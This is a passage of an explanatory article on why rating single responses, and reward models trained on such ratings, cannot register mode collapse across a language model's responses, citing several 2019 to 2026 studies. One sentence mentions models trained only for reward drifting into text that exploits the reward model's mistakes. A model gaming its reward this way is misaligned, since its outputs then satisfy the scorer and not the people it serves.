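# Why judging one response at a time cannot register a loss of diversity across responses

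## What do raters see, and what is diversity across responses?

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use human judgements to shape how the models answer. People score a single answer or choose the better of two answers to the same question, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer they favoured. Models trained this way are fluent and mostly helpful, but many are also repetitive, which becomes visible when somebody asks the same open question many times and compares the answers.

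A language model can give many different responses to the same prompt. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step. The response distribution for a prompt consists of the probabilities of every response the model could give. A user who enters the prompt once normally sees one draw from this distribution, and ten users who enter it in fresh conversations see ten. Diversity across responses is how much such draws differ from one another. A setting called temperature affects how tokens are drawn. At 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token.

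### How one rating enters training

Suppose the prompt is "Tell me a joke about coffee". The model writes two jokes and a rater picks the better one. This pairwise preference joins many thousands of others in a data set, recorded as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Some developers also collect per-response ratings, where a rater reads a single response and scores it, for example from one to seven.

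Raters cannot read everything a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers fit it to the raters' choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_1)}{\exp r(x,y_1) + \exp r(x,y_2)}$$

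Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$, exp is the exponential function, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the formula gives the raters' choices as high a probability as possible. Only the gap between two scores matters. The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and when they differ by one point, it predicts that 73% of raters will choose the higher-scoring response. If one joke wins 60 out of 100 comparisons against another, its fitted score is about 0.41 points higher.

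In the last step the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ for its response distribution on prompt $x$. $D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, in the first term over prompts from $D$ and responses drawn from $\pi$. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the language model as it stood before preference training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

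$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree. If the reference model chose evenly among ten coffee jokes and the trained model tells just one of them, it equals ln 10, or about 2.30. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly such a change is penalised, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty. Developers include it because a model trained only to maximise reward drifts into odd text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. The objective has an exact solution, which reweights the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses that solution to train on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

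The reward $r(x,y)$ scores one response at a time, even in training methods that generate responses in batches. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) draws a group of responses to the same prompt, but *Creative Priming* (2026) points out that its standard reward scores each response in isolation. That paper instead uses a reward that combines a response's quality with its distance from the other responses in the group. The KL penalty depends on the whole response distribution, but it measures distance from the reference model and does not use raters' judgements.

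### Three measures of diversity

Two hypothetical models, both given the coffee prompt, illustrate the measures. Model A always tells the same joke, while Model B tells one of ten jokes, each with equal probability.

The simplest measure is the number of distinct answers. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in information theory, also accounts for how often each answer comes up. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, entropy in bits is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions an ideal guesser would need to identify the answer. The chance that two independent draws match is $\sum_i p_i^2$.

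| Measure | Model A (one joke) | Model B (ten jokes, evenly) |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | 1 | 10 |
| Entropy | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Chance that two draws match | 1 | 0.1 |

The measures agree about these two models but can disagree about others. For example, a model might tell one joke 91% of the time and nine others 1% of the time each. It would have ten distinct answers, like Model B, but its entropy would be 0.72 bits and two draws would match with probability 0.83, close to Model A. The count of distinct answers also depends on the number of samples. Ten calls to Model B produce six or seven different jokes on average, because some repeat.

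All three measures need a rule for when two answers are the same. This is hard for jokes because a model can tell one joke in many wordings. Researchers often convert responses into lists of numbers called embeddings and measure the distance between them, but wording can dominate that distance. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), embeddings made a model called ernie-4.5 look like the clearest outlier in content, but the length and formatting of its responses accounted for the distance. Parikh therefore asked 105 models for one-word answers ("Name a tree") and matched the words exactly. On that test, ernie-4.5 fell in the more conformist half of the models.

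Diversity across responses is also different from variety within a response. Suppose a model answers the request "Give me ten coffee jokes" with the same ten jokes in the same order every time. Anyone who reads one response sees ten different jokes. But the model has only one distinct response, so the entropy across responses is zero and any two responses are certain to match.

### Mode collapse in recent models

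Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's responses on one or a few answers when many would be acceptable. The most direct way to look for it is to repeat the same prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100, 200 times at temperature 1. It returned 42 in 78% of the calls. At that rate, the chance that two calls return the same number is at least about 0.6, compared with 0.01 if every number were equally likely. The 200 calls produced 15 distinct numbers, while a uniform choice would have produced about 87.

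Newer models differed widely in how often they repeated an answer to the same request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 every time and Gemini 3 Flash returned 42 in 91% of calls, while GPT-5.4 returned its most common number, 73, in only 11% and used 59 of the hundred numbers. Collapse can be partial, and a developer's newer models need not share it to the same extent.

Asking for random numbers is artificial, so Jang and colleagues also used survey questions with five answer options, such as a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They described a person to GPT-4o by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked for that person's answer. They paired 20 questions with five of these personas and ran each of the 100 pairs 50 times. In 57 pairs the model chose the same option every time, and in 80 it chose one option more than 90% of the time. Mean entropy was 9% of the maximum.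 Many people fit the same six demographic facts but disagree with one another, and researchers who use models in place of survey respondents want the answers to show that disagreement, even if any one person would answer consistently.

The same study includes a real case like the list of ten jokes. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for 20 draws in one response, the list was varied, with proportions close to the target distribution. But ten such lists were near copies of one another, with the entries in nearly the same order each time and rank correlations of 0.966 or higher.

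Fiction leaves more room for choice. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories with 88,919 characters from 20 set-ups of ten mostly small models. The stories were in English, Spanish, French and German, and each had to work in five given pictures or words. In the baseline part of the collection, where the models named characters without special instructions, the most frequent name took 20.9% of the named characters in an average set-up. Two characters drawn at random shared a name 7.3% of the time, about as often as if names were chosen evenly from a list of 14. (These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which seldom names characters.) Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the most concentrated: two random characters shared a name 18.8% of the time, and about 200 stories had 75 characters called Elias. Elara accounted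 for 18% of names in the English stories, while the most popular name in the United States register for 2008, Jacob, accounted for 0.7% of names there.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues then tried ways of spreading the names out. The most effective method had the model propose several sets of names and rejected those already in frequent use. The chance of a match fell to 0.4%, while the share of distinct word pairs in the prose, a common measure of variety within a text, barely changed, from 0.976 to 0.970. The wording of the stories was already varied when the names were repeating across them, so checking the wording would not have revealed the repetition.

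Because those figures pool four languages, they do not describe the response distribution for a single prompt. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) came closer in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They gave five near-identical requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small open model, OLMo 7b Thinking, running each request 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained a lighthouse, 26.5% contained an Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven stock words. 56% of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", so two Claude stories picked at random would share a title at least 31% of the time.

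Uncommon answers don't prove diversity either. In Parikh's census, which sampled each model eight times per prompt, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit all eight times, while most other models said cheddar and apple.

It is not entirely clear how much of this comes from preference training. Developers usually train a model on example responses first, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Parikh sampled OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developer published a checkpoint after each stage, and found that average entropy fell from 3.19 bits to 1.35 with supervised fine-tuning, then to 1.15 with DPO and 1.09 with reinforcement learning. Part of the early drop reflects the model learning to answer questions at all. Jang and colleagues measured the distance between a model's answers and a requested distribution in the older OLMo-2, and found that DPO increased this distance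 about as much as supervised fine-tuning did. They also found that a Mistral model failed to match requested distributions, though its public description mentions no training on human preferences. One proposed cause of the loss that does come from preferences is raters' taste for familiar text, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. Whichever stage reduces diversity, one can still ask whether ratings would reveal the loss.

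Someone who reads only one story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias has no reason to object, because the repetition is visible only across stories. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), a study of about 1.1 million poems by 16 models, reports heavy reuse of stock words, opening phrases and rhyming pairs, but notes that individual users can still find the samples they see unique. Automatic scores can also miss a loss of diversity. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a case from Pandey's study of systems that use language models to carry out tasks. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation, while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Jang and colleagues conclude that an evaluation with one call per prompt cannot detect the loss at all.

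A rating that depends on one response alone cannot register how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ from one another. Average ratings can therefore stay level, or rise, while the response distribution narrows to a few answers.

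## Why does a rating of one response say nothing about the others?

If all ten coffee jokes in the earlier example deserve 7 out of 10, every response from either model gets a 7, even though Model A tells the same joke every time and Model B tells each joke a tenth of the time. Real raters disagree, but the two models' ratings still have the same average and spread if each joke draws the same mix of opinions, say a 6 from a fifth of the raters, a 7 from three fifths and an 8 from the rest. A million more ratings would give more precise estimates of both figures, but there would still be no way to tell which model the ratings came from.

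The jokes need not be equally good for this to happen. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the share of a model's responses that get score $s$ is

$$P(\text{score} = s) = \sum_{y:\, r(y) = s} \pi(y)$$

The distribution of ratings depends only on the total probability at each score, not on how the model divides that total among responses with the same score. A model that alternates between one joke rated 6 and one rated 8 gets the same distribution of ratings as a model that spreads its answers evenly over five jokes rated 6 and five rated 8. The first model's responses have an entropy of 1 bit, and the second's have an entropy of 3.32 bits.

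A list of reward model scores can still reveal a loss of diversity in one limited way. The scores have many decimals, so two different jokes almost never get exactly the same score, and counting the distinct scores roughly counts the distinct jokes. But this uses the scores only as identifiers, since the count would be the same if the reward model ranked the jokes in the opposite order. Anyone who has the texts can count the distinct jokes without the scores.

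People who work with language models run into this problem in practice. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers, one of whom complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B". Many routinely drew five to ten responses to the same prompt to see how much they varied. Before one model was available through an API, a participant had her husband and a graduate student enter prompts by hand hundreds of times to find its rarer behaviour.

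### Why no fixed score can replace a diversity measure

Training uses the average score, and the average has a limitation of its own that does not depend on ties. The expected reward of a response distribution is

$$R(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$$

If a model tells joke $a$ half the time and joke $b$ the other half, its expected reward is $\tfrac12 r(a) + \tfrac12 r(b)$. If the jokes score 6 and 8, the expected reward is 7, which is less than the model would get by always telling $b$. If both score 7, the expected reward is 7, the same as for either joke alone. The average of two numbers is never larger than both of them, so telling a mix of two jokes never has a higher expected reward than always telling the one that scores higher.

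Diversity measures are higher for an even mixture of $a$ and $b$ than for a model that only tells $a$ or only tells $b$. Entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit, the chance that two draws differ rises from 0 to one half, and the number of distinct answers rises from one to two.

Chodrow (2026), in *Measuring Diversity and Segregation with Convex Functions*, gives the general condition in an article about the populations of cities. Mixing two different populations should produce more diversity than the two had on average before:

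$$D(\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q) > \lambda D(p) + (1-\lambda) D(q)$$

Here $D$ is the diversity measure, $p$ and $q$ are two different distributions, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of $p$ in the mixture. Such a function is called strictly concave. Entropy is strictly concave, and so is the chance that two draws differ, which ecologists call the Simpson index. If expected reward replaces $D$, the two sides are always equal.

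Strict concavity is not quite enough for the argument, because it only guarantees that a mixture scores above the average of its parts. One of Chodrow's examples measures how close a population's wealth comes to a chosen distribution. It is strictly concave, yet it can be highest when everybody owns the same amount. The argument also needs every model with only one answer to count as equally undiverse, which is true of any measure that ignores which answer is which. The plain count of distinct answers fails Chodrow's condition for some mixtures (two models with the same ten jokes in different proportions, for example), but it ranks two answers above one, which is all the argument needs.

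Averaging a fixed score over single responses cannot reliably rank models by diversity. A fixed score is one that depends on the prompt and the text but not on how often the model produces that text. To rank models by diversity, the average would have to be higher for an even mixture of $a$ and $b$ than for both $a$ alone and $b$ alone. This is impossible because the mixture's average is halfway between the other two. Stretching or squeezing the scale afterwards doesn't change the order of the models.

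It also covers attempts to reward diversity through the rating form. A developer might ask raters to add a point for originality. If nine of the coffee jokes are worth 7 and an unusual tenth one gets 8, Model B averages 7.1, while a model that tells only the unusual joke averages 8. The extra point therefore favors repeating one original joke. Claude Fable 5's constant answer of gouda in Parikh's census resembled this, whatever its cause. *Creative Priming* includes an optional factor in its reward that favors responses different from those of a frozen reference model. Taken alone, this factor also gives each response a fixed score, because the reference model doesn't change during training.

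Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, reached the same conclusion by comparing the best policies for different goals. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a program learns to choose actions that bring reward, and answering a single prompt is the simplest case of it. For any fixed reward, at least one of the best policies always makes the same choice. Such a policy never maximises entropy, so no fixed reward has the same set of best policies as the goal "maximise entropy". A fixed reward can still allow variety. If ten jokes tie for the highest reward, every mixture of the ten is also best. Model A and Model B then get the same reward, and other features of training determine which one the developer gets.

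*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewarding the best of several attempts does not change this either. If one joke is worth 6 and another 8, the better of two draws from an even mixture is worth 7.5 on average, compared with 7 for a single draw, but always telling the 8-point joke still earns 8.

### An early measurement of what raters miss

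Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) studied this problem experimentally in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, before chatbots trained on preferences were common. Human evaluation was the accepted standard for generated text, and they pointed out that a model could meet it by copying sentences from its training data. Each sentence would look fine because a person wrote it, and raters could not tell which other sentences the model was unable to produce.

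They start with a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether a text comes from people or from the model, and a player has to say which. The score is twice the error rate of the best possible player, so it is 1 if the two sources are identical and 0 if they never overlap. Suppose people and Model B both tell the ten coffee jokes equally often. Even the best player is then wrong half of the time, and Model B's score is 1. Against Model A, a player who knows which joke it always tells says "model" on hearing that joke and "human" on hearing any other. That player is wrong only when a person happens to tell the same joke, which is 5% of all rounds, so Model A's score is 0.1. A rater who doesn't know that Model A always tells the same joke hears one that a person could have told every time, and so is wrong half of the time against both models.

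The best player needs just two numbers about a text $y$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from a person is

$$P(\text{human} \mid y) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y) + p_{\text{model}}(y)}$$

where $p_{\text{human}}$ and $p_{\text{model}}$ are the probabilities with which people and the model produce that text in the given context. A program can compute the second directly from the model. For the first, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers how typical each sentence was, also taking into account whether it was grammatical and correct, and averaged their answers. On sentences from the forum Reddit, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentence's actual frequency.

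The combined measure is HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation). It places each text on a plane, with the typicality rating on one axis and the model's log-probability per word on the other. A classifier predicts whether a human or the model wrote each text from the 16 other texts nearest to it, and HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate. HUSE-Q, the quality part, repeats this with the human ratings alone. HUSE-Q minus HUSE measures what the raters missed, and HUSE-D, the diversity part, is 1 minus that difference.

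The researchers tested headlines for news articles, replies to Reddit comments, last sentences for short stories, and standalone news sentences, with 100 human and 100 generated texts for each set-up. For headlines and replies, they also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely to be chosen. For the stories, they tried a program that retrieved an existing ending from the training data.

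| Task | Method | HUSE | HUSE-Q (quality) | HUSE-D (diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | Temperature 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines | Temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Reddit replies | Temperature 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Reddit replies | Temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings | Temperature 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story endings | Retrieval | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

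Lowering the temperature made the model's headlines harder to tell from human ones by ratings alone. The classifier's error rose from 29% to 46%, which is close to guessing. When the classifier also used the model's probabilities, its error fell to 13%, because the model concentrated on a narrow range of headlines and gave many human-written ones almost no probability. The news sentences, sampled at temperature 1, were hard to tell from human ones by either method (HUSE was 0.86).

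One article in the test reported that the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, had sacked their president and general manager. The human headline was "NFL's Bills shake up front office", and the model's was a clumsier one about sacking the "president GM and general manager". Both got an average rating of 4.3. The model would almost never have written the human headline, because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to those two posts, but the ratings don't reflect this.

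HUSE-D falls when the model fails to cover what people write, which is different from a loss of diversity across responses. A program that copied sentences at random from a training set of millions would have very high entropy, but HUSE could still detect it because the program cannot produce a new sentence. The experiment shows that text can become much harder to recognise as machine-written from ratings while becoming easier to recognise when the model's probabilities are available. The samples were small, and the ratings concern typicality, so the experiment does not show which headlines readers would have preferred.

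Hashimoto and colleagues considered human evaluation adequate for models sampled at temperature 1, because all the models in their paper were diverse at that setting. This advice is now out of date. Those models had only learned to imitate text, but GPT-4o kept giving Jang and colleagues the number 42 even at temperature 1.

### Scores that depend on the model's own frequencies

HUSE detects a lack of diversity because it adds the model's own probabilities to the ratings. Those probabilities can also be used to score single responses so that the average score does measure diversity. Each response's score is $-\log_2 \pi(y)$, which is high when the model seldom produces it, and the average over the model's responses is the entropy. Each of Model B's jokes gets 3.32 and Model A's only joke gets 0. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of biodiversity, describes the idea in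 terms of species. If a species makes up a share $p$ of a community, its rarity is $1/p$, and diversity is the average rarity (the geometric mean) of the community's members. By this measure, the model that told one of its ten jokes 91% of the time has a diversity of about 1.65, compared with 2 for a model that tells two jokes equally often.

This score is not fixed, so it is not a counterexample to the proof. The same joke scores 0 when Model A tells it and 3.32 when Model B does, because the score depends on how often the model tells that joke. A rater could not work this out from the text. A rater who rewards unusual jokes is judging how rare they are among jokes in general, and that rarity stays the same when the model starts repeating one of them. A model that always tells the rarest joke would therefore get the highest average rating.

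Developers do use scores of this kind, computed during training. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. The checker's verdict is a fixed score. They found that standard GRPO mostly reinforced correct proofs that the model was already likely to write, so they reduced the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter, with larger reductions for proofs that were more probable relative to the model's other attempts. Wrong proofs still earned nothing. With this change and a stronger KL penalty, the model solved 8,023 of 9,600 training problems with 32 attempts at each, compared with 7,860 under standard GRPO and 7,707 without training. It did slightly worse with only one or two attempts. *CDE* (2025) uses $-\log \pi$ more directly, as a bonus divided by the length of the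 response and capped so that a wrong answer can never earn a positive score.

The KL penalty contains the same term. For a single response, it amounts to adding $-\beta \ln \pi(y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the reward. The first part favours responses the model being trained rarely gives, and the second favours responses the reference model often gives. Ordinary preference training therefore includes some pressure towards variety, but none of it comes from the ratings.

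Rewarding entropy also has drawbacks. GX-Chen and colleagues note that the best policy then gives some probability to every possible response, including very bad ones. If the reward is $r(y)$ plus the entropy in natural units, the best policy chooses each response in proportion to $\exp r(y)$. A bad joke with reward 2 is about 150 times less likely than a good joke with reward 7. If there are ten good jokes and one bad one, the model almost never tells the bad one, but if there are a thousand bad ones, it tells one of them 40% of the time. Far more than a thousand bad jokes are possible. A model can also increase its entropy over exact texts by telling one joke in ten different ways.

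### Raters who remember earlier responses

A person can also learn a model's habits by reading a lot of its output. Gwern, an essayist, argues in *Generative AI mode collapse* (undated) that the loss of diversity persists because preference training greatly improves the default response, which users see first, while the loss "can only be seen corpus-wide and not on initial casual use". A 2024 essay on the same site, *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, similarly complains that benchmarks consider each item in isolation. Gwern took no measurements to support either point, though the HUSE experiment supports the first. The second was slightly too broad even in 2024, since *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) had already asked people to rate how different the responses in a set were. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) later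 tested 20 leading models on their ability to give several distinct and good answers to a prompt.

Gwern's remark is about casual use, and raters may not be casual users. "Elara Voss" is a good name for a heroine. According to Reif and colleagues, it appeared in no public records or published text before 2023, and language models have since produced it so often that people cite it as a sign of machine-written fiction. A rater who knows this may give a story 5 instead of 7 because of the name. That rating carries information about other responses, even though the rater sees only one story.

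The information comes from the rater's memory. A newcomer with the same taste would give the same story a 7. How quickly a newcomer would notice the repetition depends on what they read. Five stories drawn at random from Hamilton and Mimno's collection include at least two with a lighthouse about 83% of the time. A rater who gets a different kind of task each time is much less likely to notice repetition. Memory can also mislead, because a rater who has seen the name Elara in one model's output may penalize it in a story from another model that seldom uses it.

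*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures diversity with a language model in place of the experienced reader. The model is given a set of responses to one prompt, and the score reflects how hard a further response still is to predict, weighted by how plausible the responses are. The same set can score differently with a stronger or weaker model, much as two people with different experience might disagree about whether a story is stale.

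Suppose a developer trains a reward model on ratings from experienced raters, and it learns to give stories with Elara a 5 and comparable stories without her a 7. The scoring is fixed during training, so the proof still applies. A model that calls every heroine Nora gets a 7, the same as a model that uses a hundred different names. The raters' experience discourages the name Elara but gives the model being trained no reason to avoid overusing another name.

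If the developer keeps going back to the raters, they will eventually tire of Nora as well. Their ratings then follow the model's current habits, with a delay, and begin to work like the score based on $-\log \pi$. Zahavy and colleagues propose an algorithm of this form for goals such as entropy. In each round the program maximises a fixed reward, and the next reward depends on everything it has done so far. For entropy, the reward for a choice falls as its share of the earlier rounds grows. If a model has told joke $a$ in three rounds and joke $b$ in one, the scores are about 0.4 bits for $a$ and 2 bits for $b$, so in the next round it tells $b$. Over many rounds, it tells the two jokes equally often. But the algorithm guarantees this only for the average over all rounds, and in any one round the model may tell a single joke. If the developer released only the latest version, users would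 get only Elara one year and only Nora the next.

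## Do comparisons of two or more responses do any better?

Unlike a rater of single responses, a rater who compares two responses to the same prompt can see whether they are alike. If both are independent draws from one model, the chance that they match is $\sum_i p_i^2$, one of the three diversity measures applied earlier to the coffee jokes. If raters are asked "Are these two the same?" about many such pairs, the share they judge the same is a direct estimate of that chance.

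Suppose one model chooses evenly among 100 answers, while another gives a favourite answer 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each. The chances of a match are

$$100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.01 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^2 + 10 \times 0.01^2 = 0.811$$

Out of 1,000 pairs from each model, about 10 from the first and 811 from the second would match. Even one pair is informative, since a match is 81 times as likely with the second model as with the first. But both responses in a pair must come from the same model. If two models each tell only one joke, and the jokes are different, a pair with one response from each never matches, even though neither model has any diversity.

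Raters comparing two responses judge which is better, not whether they differ. When the responses are identical, the rater has to pick one at random or call a tie. A random pick enters the data set like any other preference. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts an even split for two identical texts whatever their score, so the pair has no effect on the reward model. Allowing ties does not help much, because raters also use them for different jokes that are equally good. As with scores for single responses, matches can be counted from the texts alone, without any ratings.

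If nine out of ten raters prefer the same response in a pair, the two responses are almost certainly not identical. But how often raters agree like this depends on how much the responses vary in quality. A model that picks at random between two jokes, one rated 6 and one rated 8, produces an unequal pair half of the time, and so does a model that picks at random from ten jokes, five rated 6 and five rated 8.

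Averaging over many comparisons does not recover the lost information either. If both responses come from the same model, the average chance that the first one wins is

$$\sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi(y')\,P(y \succ y') = \tfrac12$$

Any two responses are as likely to appear in one order as in the other, and the two chances of winning add up to 1. The result is one half for a model with one joke and for a model with a hundred. Developers more often compare a model with a fixed rival. If $q$ is the rival's response distribution, the model's win rate is

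$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,w(y), \qquad w(y) = \sum_{y'} q(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

Here $w(y)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats a random response from the rival. This chance does not depend on how often the model being tested produces $y$, so $w(y)$ is a fixed score. The earlier proof about mixtures therefore applies to win rates too.

### Ranking several responses

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, 6 for four responses and 36 for nine, and trained the reward model on these pairs.

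The labellers also scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. None of these questions was about how similar the responses were. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, so two copies of one joke could be tied, and so could two different jokes that were equally good. A ranking records the order of the responses, and the reward model turns that order into a separate score for each one.

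Someone who reads several responses together is more likely to notice a repeat, but small groups reveal only severe repetition. With 100 equally likely answers, the chance that five draws contain at least one repeat is

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.96 \approx 0.097$$

A model with 100 equally likely answers has a 31% chance of repeating an answer in nine draws, the most that InstructGPT's labellers ranked at once. The chance passes one half at 13 draws. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time repeats an answer in more than 99.9% of groups of five, so its lack of diversity would be obvious. A model with 20 equally likely answers does so in 42% of groups of five, so one group is not enough to distinguish it reliably from the model with 100.

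A labeller who notices a repeat might let it affect the ranking. Suppose three out of five responses are the same joke, and the labeller ranks the first copy on its merits but puts the other two last because they are no longer funny. The reward model has to give all three copies the same score, so the joke's score falls below what a single copy would have received. Common jokes would lose more than rare ones, so the scores would partly reflect the model's habits at the time. They would go out of date as the model changed, as would the scores from the raters who were tired of Elara. But the guiding question in the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations was about receiving one response, namely which output the labeller would rather receive from a customer assistant.

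### Asking about similarity

For NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues themselves labelled 1,100 pairs of responses as the same or different. They counted two responses as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the pairs, and it agreed with their labels on 79% of the remaining 100. They then used it to sort ten responses to each prompt into groups of equivalent answers. Of three models from 2024, GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76, while Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, gave 6.74.

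*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reused the labels to train another classifier, which reached 78%. Asking GPT-4o or o1-mini, another OpenAI model, whether two responses were equivalent gave answers that matched the human labels less well. Errors at this rate distort the match calculation. If a classifier is wrong about 21% of matching pairs and 21% of different ones, two responses from the model with 100 equally likely answers appear to match 22% of the time, and two from the model with a 90% favourite appear to match 68% of the time. The models are still in the right order, but the measured gap between them is much smaller than the true one.

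People agree fairly well on whether two responses differ meaningfully. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, showed 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses to 22 people, who labelled each pair "same" or "different". The researchers didn't ask for preferences because they wanted to separate diversity from quality. Half of the participants used a general definition of a meaningful difference, and the other half used one suited to the type of task, such as a different plot or setting for a story. The two groups' majority labels had a correlation of 0.90. Within a group, labels agreed 90% of the time overall, but 99% of the time for questions with one correct answer and 74% for creative writing, where diversity matters more. For comparison, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's training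 labellers agreed 73% of the time in their preferences, although on different material.

People can also find it hard to judge larger groups of responses consistently. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), five people chose the more diverse of two sets of sentences. Their agreement was 0.45 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

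The labels also depend on what counts as a difference. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark for how a system's memory of earlier conversations affects the diversity of its answers, uses the same definition as NoveltyBench. Under this definition, two stories are equivalent if only the character names differ, and different if the plots differ, even if both heroes are called Elias. These labels would therefore not capture the repeated names that Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted.

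A yes-or-no answer does not show how different two responses are. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, a method they first published in 2023, propose showing a person three items and asking which two are most similar and which two are most different. With two items, the person would have to put a number on their similarity, and a larger group would take longer to judge. A model then learns to describe each item with a list of numbers, so that the similarities between these descriptions reproduce the person's answers:

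$$P\big[(x_i,x_j)\text{ more similar than }(x_i,x_k)\big] = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda\, s_{ij}\big)}{\exp\big(\lambda\, s_{ij}\big)+\exp\big(\lambda\, s_{ik}\big)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the descriptions of items $i$ and $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the prediction responds to differences in similarity. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the similarity of a pair in place of the score of a response. The same mathematics that produces a reward model can therefore produce a measure of diversity if the raters judge similarity.

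Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots rather than on text. They used 25,000 triples of recorded movements from four kinds of robot, and a program, not people, answered the questions by comparing how much of the time each foot touched the ground. On new triples, the trained model identified both the most similar and the most different pair between 31% and 72% of the time, depending on the robot. Random guessing would succeed 17% of the time. An autoencoder, which learns descriptions from the recordings without any answers about similarity, scored between 17% and 37%.

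The researchers then used the learned descriptions to search for varied and effective ways of walking. They scored each search by adding up the quality of the best solution it found for each type of behaviour. The method beat the autoencoder for all four robots, but scored only a third to a half as high as the search did with the true measurements. The program's answers were always consistent, which human raters' would not be, and 25,000 triples is a lot to ask people to judge. The experiments show that answers about similarity can be enough to learn a useful measure, but they don't show whether people's answers about jokes or stories would be consistent enough.

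### Can preferences describe a mixture?

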